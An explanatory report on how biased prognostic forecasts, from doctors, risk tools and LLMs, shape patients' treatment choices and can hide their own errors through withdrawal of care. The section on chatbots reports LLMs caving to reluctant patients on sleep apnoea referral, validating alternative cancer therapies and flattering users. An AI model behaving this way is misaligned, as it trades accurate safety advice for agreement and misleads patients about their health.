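The drop may have been so large because people start out very optimistic about CPR. Cardiovascular Business' *JME: Hospitalized patients need better understanding of CPR, outcomes* describes a survey in which hospital patients put the chance of surviving CPR and going home at 60% on average, while the actual figure was about 18%. If the Denver patients began with a similar guess, learning the odds lowered their estimate by about 45 points and the share who wanted CPR by 19 points, or roughly four points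 for every ten-point drop in the estimate. At that rate, a tool that overstated survival by ten points would lead about four more patients in every 100 to choose CPR. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of patients and assumes that choices change at a constant rate with the odds.

Patients care about the condition they would be left in as well as whether they survive. Fried and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, questioned 226 people aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or lung disease. They asked whether each person would accept a treatment when the alternative was death, and varied the burden of the treatment, its outcome and the chance of a bad outcome. Almost everyone (98.7%) would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health. But 74.4% would refuse it if they would survive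 with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if they would survive with severe cognitive impairment.

As the chance of a bad outcome rose, fewer people accepted treatment, and fewer accepted a given risk of impairment than the same risk of death. The same error could therefore change more decisions in a forecast of disability than in a forecast of death. GPT-5's forecasts after bleeding in the brain were too hopeful about death and disability combined, and these patients would have cared most about that kind of forecast. The scenarios were hypothetical, but Fried and colleagues varied the probability themselves, so it must have caused the change in answers.

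### What patients believed in SUPPORT

Evidence from patients facing real decisions is mostly correlational. Weeks, Cook and colleagues (1998), in *Relationship Between Cancer Patients' Predictions of Prognosis and Their Treatment Preferences*, studied 917 patients in the SUPPORT study hospitalized with advanced lung cancer or with colon cancer that had spread to the liver. Each patient estimated their chance of living six months and said whether they preferred treatment to extend life or treatment to relieve pain and discomfort.

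Patients who expected to live at least six months had 2.6 times the odds of preferring life-extending treatment, compared with those who saw at least a 10% chance of dying within that time (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7). If 40% of the less hopeful patients wanted such treatment, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 63% of the more hopeful ones did. The odds ratio was 8.5 among patients who put their chance of surviving six months above 90% when their doctor put it at 10% or less, but the interval was wide (3.0 to 24.0) because there were few such patients.

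These figures do not show that a more accurate forecast would have changed the patients' preferences. Someone determined to fight the disease may want every treatment and, for the same reason, refuse to believe that death is near. Murphy and colleagues' interviews make it more plausible that patients' beliefs at least partly determine their preferences, because preferences changed after patients received the information. But a single number about CPR from an interviewer is much easier to accept than a forecast of one's own death from cancer.

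### Ninety survive or ten die

The same prognosis can be stated as a probability of survival or of death, and the choice affects decisions. In a classic experiment, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, which *Flipping Patients and Frames* retells, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked patients and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better survival at five years but carried a risk of dying during or soon after the operation. Some participants read that 90 of 100 patients survive the operation, and others read that 10 of 100 die. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later reported that 18% chose radiation when given survival figures and 44% when given death figures.

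A change of wording therefore moved 26 people in every 100, far more than the four in 100 estimated above for a ten-point bias in the odds of surviving CPR. The two decisions are too different for a strict comparison, but a hospital that checks a tool's calibration and ignores the wording of its results may be neglecting the larger influence. van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, reviewed 28 studies and also concluded that framing affects treatment choice. They rated only half of the 14 randomised studies as high quality, and some participants were healthy volunteers imagining they had cancer.

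The wording can also change how families judge the person who delivers the forecast. Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, showed 220 parents of children born very preterm two videos of a doctor discussing a baby with a severe brain bleed. The baby had a 50% chance of survival and, if it survived, a 50% chance of impairment. In one video the doctor spoke of the chances of survival and of a life without impairment, and in the other of the risks of death and impairment. These are the results for the video each parent saw first:

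| Parents' rating | Optimistic wording | Pessimistic wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's professionalism (7–35) | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| Doctor's compassion (5–50) | 34.5 | 14.9 |
| Feeling informed about the prognosis (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Optimism about survival (1–7) | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Hope for the baby's future (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.3 |

After watching both videos, 89.1% of the parents preferred the optimistic version. The doctor's expression and manner matched the words in each video, so wording alone cannot explain the differences. All the parents had a child who had survived, which may have made them more likely to favor the optimistic version. Forth and colleagues did not ask the parents to choose a treatment, so the trial shows an effect on hope and trust but did not test the effect on decisions.

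Families may judge prognosis less accurately when asked about the chance of death rather than survival. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, relatives' estimates of intensive care patients' chance of survival had an AUROC of 0.69, but their estimates of the chance of death had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than guessing. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit a reluctance to think about a relative's death.

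### What people make of a median

Patients have to understand a number before it can affect their choices, and some standard ones are hard to understand. In a small interview study in van de Water and colleagues' review, only eight of 26 participants correctly understood median survival, the time by which half of a group has died. Many thought it meant the average. Sixteen understood the percentage of patients who survive, and 18 understood an estimate of remaining lifespan. In another study, 73% interpreted a median correctly, so the result depends a good deal on whom researchers ask and how they ask.

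Van de Water and colleagues found that people understood precise figures for side effects and complications better than verbal descriptions, and they advise clinicians not to rely on words alone. This advice has a drawback when a tool is biased, because an exact number passes on the whole error. Someone who hears "a serious risk" will probably imagine much the same danger whether the tool calculated 30% or 40%.

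People who are comfortable with numbers seem more willing to act on medical recommendations in general. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, gave 1,185 US adults six medical scenarios. For each standard deviation increase in self-rated numeracy, the odds that a person would be likely rather than unlikely to follow the recommendation rose by a third. Higher health literacy had a smaller effect in the same direction. The recommendations were presumably all sound, so the survey cannot show whether more numerate patients would be better at resisting a bad one or more likely to follow it.

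### Does good news meet less resistance?

Patients and families seem to accept an optimistic forecast more readily than a pessimistic one. Relatives of intensive care patients took good odds of survival at face value but read grim odds as better than stated. When the same facts were presented more or less hopefully, parents thought the hopeful doctor more professional and felt better informed. People also seem to trust an AI more when it agrees with them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes experiments in which more than 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots. Participants found flattering chatbots more trustworthy than critical ones, yet rated the two as equally objective. Those conversations were not about illness, but a patient who hopes to live has at least as strong a reason to welcome agreement.

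Part of the difference would arise even if patients gave both forecasts the same weight. Suppose the true chance of survival is 15%, and a family adds ten points to any grim figure. If a pessimistic tool gives 5%, the family believes 15%, which happens to be right. If an optimistic tool errs by the same amount and gives 25%, the family believes 35%, which is 20 points too high.

Other findings suggest the opposite. Parents in Forth and colleagues' study who misremembered the baby's chance of survival more often recalled it as too low than too high, whichever video they had seen. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, cites a study in which patients agreed more closely with their oncologist about the chance of cure if the oncologist had made at least one pessimistic statement. Optimistic statements made no difference. Some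 patients evidently do take in bad news, and good news may change little because they already believe it.

Rossi and colleagues' survey included one reassuring prediction, that a patient with heart failure was at low risk and could go home from the emergency department. People were less willing to follow this recommendation than any of the other five, which all called for a test, treatment or vaccine. This suggests that patients may resist an optimistic forecast when it would mean less care. It is weak evidence about how people respond to good news in general, because leaving hospital may feel dangerous whatever a computer predicts, and people were almost as unwilling to have a psychiatric evaluation.

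None of these studies directly tests whether patients resist optimistic forecasts less than pessimistic ones. To test this, researchers would need to ask patients for their own estimates, randomly give them a forecast that was either accurate or too high or too low by the same amount, and measure how far their estimates moved. For now, the claim is a reasonable inference, best supported where the optimistic forecast also leads to the treatment the patient wants.

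### Patients who ask a chatbot

A chatbot can give different answers to the same medical facts. At a congress in September 2026, Deeban Ratneswaran and colleagues presented a test of five free chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok) on sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They wrote seven cases that all met guideline criteria for referral to a sleep study. The simulated patients cooperated in half of the 700 conversations, and played down their symptoms and resisted referral in the other half.

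The chatbots recommended a specialist assessment in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients. With reluctant patients, they maintained that recommendation in 225 of 350 conversations (64.3%), according to epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (2026). The best chatbot maintained it 85.7% of the time and the worst 55.7%. RT, a trade magazine on respiratory care, reports that the chatbots did so only 22% of the time in a textbook severe case and 32% of the time for a man who had already fallen asleep at the wheel. If every case had the same number of conversations, the rate for the other five cases was about 79%, so these two account for much of the failure.

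epocrates notes that every error ran towards reassurance. The design made that almost inevitable, because every patient needed a referral and the only way to fail was to drop it. A fair test of direction would also include healthy patients who insist that something is badly wrong.

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) did vary the direction. They asked 14 LLMs about 15 proven cancer treatments and 15 alternative therapies, with wording that expressed either support for the treatment or doubt about it.

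| The user's wording | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|
| Favours an alternative therapy | 15.4% |
| Doubts an alternative therapy | 1.6% |
| Doubts a proven treatment | 13.4% |
| Favours a proven treatment | 8.7% |

The LLMs tended to agree with false hope about alternative therapies and, less clearly, with unfounded fear of proven ones, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The direction of this error depends on the user's existing belief, unlike the built-in bias that OptimismBench was designed to measure. Among patients with advanced cancer, who are often more hopeful than their doctors, the error would mostly add optimism.

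The percentages probably overstate the danger to patients. In each conversation, the user's last request was for promotional text for a blog, which few patients ask for, and the LLMs wrote misleading promotional content in 105 of the 125 unsafe conversations. The share of unsafe conversations also varied by model, from 0.8% for three of them to 36.8% for a small version of DeepSeek R1, and developers have since released newer models.

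In Kouzy and colleagues' study, conversations with several turns were safer than isolated questions (5.2% unsafe against 14.7%), whereas in the sleep apnoea test the advice got much worse over several turns. This may be because that study's scripted users moved from one fixed question to the next, so an LLM could refer back to its earlier caution, while the reluctant sleep apnoea patients kept arguing against the advice.

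A chatbot can also mislead by leaving things out. *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLMs on 38 uncertainties that US Food and Drug Administration reviewers had found in the trial evidence for ten new cancer drugs. When asked how well each drug worked, the LLMs each mentioned two to four of the 38. When asked directly whether anything was uncertain, they mentioned five to eight, and most gave similar, vague caveats for every drug.

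For nine of the ten drugs, the reviewers had doubted whether the results would apply to patients outside the trial. If the people in a lung cancer trial were younger and fitter than the 71-year-old man, their survival rates would overstate his chances, and he couldn't tell that from the chatbot's answer. But some of the uncertainties date from 2019, and later research may have settled a few of them, so an LLM that left those out was not necessarily wrong.

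Patients' questions can rest on false assumptions that the answer never corrects. Zhu, Chen and colleagues collected 585 such questions about cancer for *Cancer-Myth*, and no leading LLM, including GPT-5, corrected the assumption in more than 43% of them. They chose the questions to be difficult, so the failure rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. A false assumption can also be pessimistic, for instance that cancer is untreatable once it has spread, so the score is not evidence that LLMs lean towards hope.

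Telling the LLMs to be careful raised the share of false assumptions they caught to 80%, but they then wrongly reported false assumptions in 41% of 150 questions that had none. If 100 of 1,000 patient questions contained a false assumption, a careful LLM would catch 80 of them and wrongly correct 369 of the other 900. More than four in five of its corrections would be mistaken, and patients would soon learn to ignore them.

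No one knows how often any of this harms someone. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) mentions an elderly man who, after ChatGPT reassured him, delayed seeking care for a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The paper adds that such cases may go unreported, because few people would search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

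### Trials with an AI forecast for the patient

Very few trials have shown AI forecasts to patients facing a real decision. In the clearest example, *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 patients in Texas with advanced knee arthritis to either education alone or education plus questions about their preferences and a personal AI forecast of the benefits and risks of knee replacement. Patients and surgeons in the AI group went through the forecast before they discussed treatment.

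The AI group scored higher on decision quality (84.4 against 71.4 out of 100) and had less regret after six to nine months. In the AI group, 24.8% had a knee replacement, compared with 15.0% of the other patients. This difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 1 percentage point lower in the AI group to 21 points higher. The forecasts may have persuaded some patients to have surgery, or they may have had no effect on that choice. Only the AI group answered the questions about preferences, which could also explain part of any difference.

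The trial did not test whether the forecasts were too hopeful, and the benefit model's AUROC of 0.77 cannot show whether they were. High decision quality does not rule out this bias either, because the score measures how well patient and surgeon discussed the options, and they can discuss a wrong forecast well. An earlier, smaller trial of the same tool, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), also found gains in patient satisfaction and shared decision-making, but these did not reappear in the larger trial.

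*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) reports PRIMA-AI, a Berlin trial involving a more serious prognosis. It included 76 people whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For half of them, the doctor could open an AI estimate of the risk that the kidney would fail within a year. Over 12 months, 39% of these patients and 40% of the others recalled a conversation about what to do if it failed, and distress did not differ between the groups. But all the doctors except one said they had used the estimate in 30% of visits or fewer, so most patients probably never heard it. The trial therefore offers little reassurance that hearing such a forecast does not cause distress.

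A trial in Taiwan planned to discuss AI forecasts of breast cancer recurrence with newly diagnosed women. The registry record, *Using AI to predict breast cancer recurrence and guide treatment decisions* (ISRCTN, 2025), gives no results. The trial's main outcome is the women's satisfaction with their decision and confidence in it, and it measures their understanding of the risk with a questionnaire on fear of progression. A tool that gave falsely hopeful forecasts could do well on all of these measures. Parents in the study by Forth and colleagues were more satisfied and felt better informed when the doctor simply sounded more hopeful.

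Patients may discount a forecast because it comes from AI. Among about 13,500 hospital patients in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 41.8% trusted AI to give accurate information about their response to treatment. Participants in Rossi and colleagues' study also trusted a doctor with AI less than a doctor alone, but they were almost equally willing to follow either. Patients who report distrusting AI may therefore still follow a biased forecast, particularly when their own doctor presents it.

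### The right not to know

Some patients do not want a number. In one study in van de Water and colleagues' review, 28% of cancer patients wanted information about five-year survival in words only, and 3% wanted none. The family medicine residents interviewed for *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* all thought that patients should control the use of AI survival estimates, and one said that it "has to be the patient's choice if they wanted to know". Some residents feared that learning of a short life expectancy early in an illness could do harm.

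A doctor can ask whether a patient wants a forecast before giving one, but software that posts a risk score to the patient's online record may not. Rossi and colleagues point out that US rules on access to records make patients more likely to come across AI scores on their own. A chatbot could also mention survival to someone who asked only about side effects.

A biased prognosis can still affect a patient who chooses not to hear it. If the man with lung cancer prefers not to know, his oncologist may still see the tool's 30% and postpone the serious-illness conversation, and he loses the chance to question the figure. He can still tell her what he would want if time were short, so she can plan for that possibility without giving him a forecast.

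### Hope and a kinder number

Many people would defend a forecast that is deliberately a little too hopeful. Jane Weeks, who led the 1998 study, told Medical Economics that people commonly believe "it is cruel to take away hope" by making patients face their prognosis. This belief has some merit, because hope is valuable for its own sake, every forecast is uncertain, and a person with days to live and no decisions left may gain nothing from a more accurate one.

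The main objection to overstating a prognosis out of kindness is that a patient facing a decision will base it on a false premise. Take a woman who would accept CPR at a 40% chance of survival but not at 15%. If the real chance is 15% and her doctor says 40%, she agrees to something she would refuse if she knew the real chance. Choosing not to hear a number is different, because she knows what she has given up. Optimism also did not seem to prolong life in SUPPORT. Patients who preferred life-extending treatment were more likely to receive aggressive care, but after adjustment for known prognostic factors they were no more likely to be alive at six months.

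The case for giving patients an overly optimistic estimate is even weaker when the estimate comes from a tool. A doctor can judge whether a particular patient wants comfort or accuracy, but a tool biased toward optimism gives overly hopeful estimates to everyone, including the doctor. Doctors in the Chicago study already planned to give patients longer survival estimates than they privately believed, so they would add their own optimism to the tool's.

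Doctors can also offer hope without changing the forecast. In the study by Forth and colleagues, parents were more hopeful after the optimistic video, although both videos gave the baby the same 50% chance. In the systematic review of palliative cancer care, patients found it more hopeful and less upsetting to hear a worst, typical and best case than a median. If survival follows an exponential curve with a median of 12 months, one patient in ten dies within about two months, half die between five months and two years, and one in ten lives longer than 40 months. The chance of living past 40 months gives a patient something to hope for, and it is part of the same forecast as the 12-month median.

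The three cases still depend on an accurate median. If a tool overestimates the median as 18 months instead of 12, the worst case lengthens by less than a month and the best case by 20 months. Most of the error is therefore in the best case, which a hopeful patient is most likely to remember.

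## Can a biased forecast hide its own error?

A hospital that suspects a tool of bias can compare the tool's forecasts with what happened to patients, but this works only if the forecasts did not affect the outcomes. If doctors give or withhold a life-prolonging treatment because of a forecast, they change the death rate that the hospital will later use to judge that forecast. A prediction is self-fulfilling if the resulting change in care makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if it makes that outcome less likely.

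### One hundred patients at 90%

Suppose 100 intensive care patients each have a 60% risk of dying with full treatment, but a pessimistic tool puts the risk at 90%. Because of the forecast, doctors and families withdraw treatment from 80 patients, who all die. The other 20 continue with full treatment, and 12 of them die. That makes 92 deaths against 90 predicted, so the tool looks almost perfectly calibrated. With full treatment for everyone, 60 would have died, so the forecast led to 32 extra deaths that hide its error.

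Now suppose an optimistic tool puts the same patients' risk of death at 30%. Nobody withdraws treatment, 60 patients die, and anyone who counts the deaths can see that the tool was wrong.

| Forecast risk | Treatment withdrawn | Deaths | Observed/expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | from 80 patients | 92 | 1.02 |
| 90% | from 50 patients | 80 | 0.89 |
| 90% | from nobody | 60 | 0.67 |
| 30% | from nobody | 60 | 2.00 |

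The table also shows that withdrawing treatment can partly hide a pessimistic error. If doctors withdraw treatment from 50 patients, the tool seems to be 10 percentage points too pessimistic when it is really 30.

Some evidence of the error remains in the 20 patients who continued treatment. If their risk had really been 90%, the chance of 12 or fewer deaths would have been less than one in 2,000. But the hospital would have to analyse these patients separately, and someone could object that they continued treatment because they were healthier to begin with, which would often be true in a real hospital.

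A pessimistic forecast for a treatable patient can therefore be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life support, because a patient who depends on life support will almost certainly die without it. Optimistic errors are more likely to be exposed, because continuing treatment doesn't guarantee survival. If a hospital corrects its tools whenever deaths differ from predictions, it will catch more of the optimistic errors, so the remaining errors will tend to be pessimistic. This is only a deduction from the arithmetic. Even when an optimistic error is exposed, it is too late to help the patient. If the man with lung cancer dies before his oncologist has the postponed conversation, his death is evidence against the tool, but he has already missed the conversation.

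### Warnings that bring effective care

The asymmetry reverses when a high forecast leads to more care. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of death under usual care, and a tool correctly predicts it. The hospital sends everyone above 30% to a specialist team, which cuts the risk to 25%. 25 patients die, so the observed/expected ratio is 0.63 and the correct forecast looks too pessimistic. If analysts then recalibrate the tool to 25%, the next 100 patients fall below the cut-off and miss the specialist team, and 40 of them die.

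An optimistic forecast can also be self-fulfilling if it qualifies patients for a scarce treatment. If 50% of a group would die without the treatment and 30% with it, a tool that predicts 30% will die is too optimistic about what would happen without the treatment. But if that forecast qualifies them for the treatment, 30% die, as predicted. The forecast helps these patients, although others may miss out on the treatment as a result.

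### A more accurate model and more deaths

The tool that predicted 90% was wrong about treated patients from the start, but an accurate model can also do harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the better forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

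Some invented figures for 100 patients of each kind show the effect on the model's AUROC:

| Policy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model ranks patients better than before because the gap between the two groups has widened.

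The formal result assumes a simple case in which the model uses one binary patient characteristic to predict a binary outcome, and there is only one treatment. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling when doctors treat the patients with good forecasts and the treatment harms neither group. The model is harmful if it takes treatment away from a group that would have benefited.

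Because only one group's care changes under these assumptions, a change in AUROC shows whether the model helped or harmed that group, provided one knows the earlier policy:

| Before the model | With the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only good forecasts treated | harm | benefit |
| No one treated | Only good forecasts treated | benefit | harm |
| Everyone treated | Only poor forecasts treated | benefit | harm |
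| No one treated | Only poor forecasts treated | harm | benefit |

A hospital that withdraws a model because its AUROC has fallen may therefore end a policy that saved lives. But van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend this table as a routine test, because few hospitals treated everyone or no one before they installed a model, and the proof does not yet cover models with many inputs. In their simulations, harmful models appeared even with moderate treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy before deployment, so even an excellent external validation cannot rule out harm.

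A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either no group's treatment changed or the change made no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That holds for treatments meant to change the predicted outcome, but a mortality forecast can still be useful if it prompts a serious-illness conversation that lets a patient choose his care, even if he dies on the same day as he otherwise would have.

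In the example of the 100 patients, if doctors had been giving everyone full treatment before the tool arrived, a test on those earlier patients would have shown 60 deaths against 90 predicted. The tool would have passed only if doctors were already withdrawing treatment from about 80 patients in every 100. In that case it is calibrated before and after deployment, leaves treatment unchanged, and supports a practice that causes 32 avoidable deaths.

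### Early limits on care after brain haemorrhage

Neurology comes closest to that situation. According to *Burying our mistakes*, as many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. A patient who cannot breathe alone will die without a ventilator, but it is uncertain how many of these patients would have recovered with more treatment. The studies examine doctors' judgements and simple scores rather than AI tools, but developers train AI tools on the same kind of records.

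*Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker, 2001) reports on 87 patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 30 died. Doctors had withdrawn support from 23 of the 30. When the researchers added withdrawal to a model of outcome, no other variable had any predictive value. This is weaker evidence of a self-fulfilling prophecy than it seems, because death always follows withdrawal in such patients. Withdrawal alone therefore accounts for 23 of the deaths, leaving only seven for the other variables to predict. The result could be the same even if all 23 patients had been certain to die anyway.

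Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015), in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*, tested what happens when doctors avoid limiting care early. They followed patients with severe brain bleeds who had no new do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order in the first five days. A DNR order should rule out only resuscitation, but there is evidence that it also leads to other limits on care. The ICH Score, a bedside scale from 2001, predicted that 50% of these patients would die within 30 days. *Treatment of intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that 20.2% did, and that by 90 days 29.9% had recovered to moderate disability or better.

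An observed/expected ratio of 0.40 is a large error, but avoiding DNR orders may explain only part of it. The study had no comparison group, and care had improved since 2001. The patients were also a selected group. The University of Maryland School of Medicine reports that 109 of 417 patients with severe bleeds entered the study and 148 had received a DNR order before the fifth day. Those 148 may have been sicker in ways the score does not measure.

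A hospital in Salford, England, introduced a package of recommended early care for all patients with brain haemorrhage, and deaths within 30 days fell by 44% in relative terms. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* cites an analysis that attributed about half of this effect to fewer DNR orders in the first 24 hours. This is evidence that early limits on care contribute to deaths, but other things may have changed at the hospital at the same time. The estimate also assumes that the analysts measured everything that influenced both DNR orders and deaths.

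Simple comparisons of patients with and without such orders are much weaker evidence of cause. In a Swedish study, *Predictors of do-not-attempt-resuscitation decisions*, 16% of patients with an order survived for a year, compared with 87% of the others. The death rate was still 5.7 times as high after adjustment for age, other illnesses and the severity of the bleed. But doctors write these orders for patients they expect to die, often because of bedside signs that registries don't record.

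Whether a biased forecast can hide its own error also depends on the outcome it predicts. Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera (2016), in *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage*, built models from patients who had received full treatment and applied them to 26 patients who had died after withdrawal. With continued treatment, the median predicted risk of dying in hospital was 35%, but the median predicted risk of death or severe disability at 12 months was 98%. On these figures, withdrawal made a forecast of death come true for many patients who might have left hospital alive, but it hardly affected whether a forecast of death or severe disability came true. The difference matters to patients, since most of those Fried and colleagues questioned would refuse treatment that left them severely impaired. The models could be too pessimistic, though, if the 26 patients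 differed from those who continued treatment.

### Coma after cardiac arrest

The best comparison comes from countries with different customs on withdrawing treatment. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 497 patients from two international trials who were unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Their doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after the arrest because of a poor neurological prognosis. The researchers matched as many of them as they could to similar patients in South Korea and Italy, where the hospitals studied rarely or never withdrew treatment. European guidelines treat two or more listed signs, such as certain patterns of brain activity, as grounds for expecting a poor outcome.

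Among patients with at least two signs, nobody in any group was living independently after six months. In the comparison groups, 15% of the Korean patients and 25% of the Italian patients survived, all with severe disability. The poor forecast seems to have been right for these patients, and withdrawal changed only whether they died or survived with severe disability.

Across all the matched patients, whatever their number of signs, the results were very different:

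| Comparison group | Good outcome after withdrawal | Good outcome without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) |
| Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) |

Lagebrant and colleagues present these percentages as results for patients with an uncertain prognosis, but the totals also include patients with two or more signs, none of whom recovered well. Among patients with fewer than two recorded signs, about 37% of the 148 Korean patients and about 46% of the 94 Italian patients recovered well.

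If withdrawal caused the whole difference, doctors ended treatment for many people who would have lived independently. The true effect is probably smaller. The study matched patients on variables including age, the length of the arrest and the number of poor signs, but not on whether the comparison patient was still unconscious when the matched patient's treatment ended, typically on the sixth day. Some comparison patients may already have been awake by then. The study therefore makes it likely that some withdrawals were mistaken, but not that a third or more were.

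Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients in Pittsburgh, of whom 1,431 had died after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or another arrest. Small panels drawn from 38 specialists reviewed every case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of cases, and at 10% or more in only 14%.

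These estimates are not independent evidence of the patients' true chances. The experts knew the patients had died, and they had gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawal is common. As Elmer and colleagues point out, a death after withdrawal seems to confirm that the prognosis was poor, so even specialists have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Retraining on the outcomes

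Developers often retrain a tool on data from recent patients, which is sensible if survival has changed for reasons unrelated to the tool. If the tool's forecasts changed survival, retraining builds their effect into the next version. In the example of the 100 patients, a retrained tool would put the risk of death at 92% instead of 90%. If the higher figure led doctors to withdraw treatment from 85 of the next 100 patients, 94 would die, and the version after that would put the risk at 94%. Each version would look well calibrated on the patients treated while it was in use.

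Such a tool can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients' survival may get worse without it. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them will receive it.

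Leaving patients who had treatment withdrawn out of the training data can produce the opposite bias. In the example, the 20 remaining patients give the correct figure of 60% only because they had the same risk as everyone else. Suppose instead that the 80 patients who had treatment withdrawn had a 70% risk with full treatment, and the other 20 had a 20% risk. The average would still be 60%, but a model trained only on the 20 would predict 20%. Counting every patient who had treatment withdrawn as a possible survivor is no better. In Elmer and colleagues' data, it would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%.

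Developers also cannot add withdrawal of treatment as an ordinary input, because nobody knows at the time of the forecast whether it will happen. According to NEJM Journal Watch, existing models for brain haemorrhage do not account for early limits on care and may therefore be too pessimistic, particularly about severe bleeds.

Limits on care can also distort tests of LLMs. GPT-5's forecasts were too optimistic for patients with brain haemorrhage in Japan, but Matsumoto and colleagues did not analyse how many of these patients had limits on their care. Such limits probably explain little of the error, because death and disability both counted as a poor outcome. If a patient who would have survived with a disability died because treatment was withdrawn, the number of poor outcomes would not have changed. In a test of mortality forecasts, such a death would have made the LLM's forecasts look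 more optimistic than they were.

### Breaking the loop

A tool can state which treatment its forecast assumes. For the 100 patients, it would give a 60% risk of death with full treatment and nearly 100% without it. The retrained tool's 92% mixes the two, so it isn't the risk under either choice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, but these methods need either large randomised trials with detailed patient data or records of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Randomly withdrawing life support would be very hard to justify, so developers will usually have to rely on records. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who look frail and the records don't mention frailty, the model will underestimate the risk with full treatment. And if some kinds of patients never receive full treatment, the records contain no outcomes from which to estimate their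 risk with it.

Delaying decisions allows time to find out whether a forecast was wrong. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 German patients who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year. In tests during the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later recovered well had no pupil or corneal reflexes, a sign of poor prognosis. When the researchers used the latest test within two weeks, this was true of only 1 of 33. No patient with two or more poor signs within two weeks recovered well, but with only 33 good outcomes, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%. The study excluded 39 patients whose treatment was withdrawn early, but their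 test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly.

Some trials now build a delay into their protocols. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes one that advises against withdrawing treatment for neurological reasons alone in the first 72 hours. With a delay, some patients who would have died will survive with disabilities they would not have accepted. A wrong forecast in the second week can also still lead to withdrawal, and the patient's death will then seem to confirm it.

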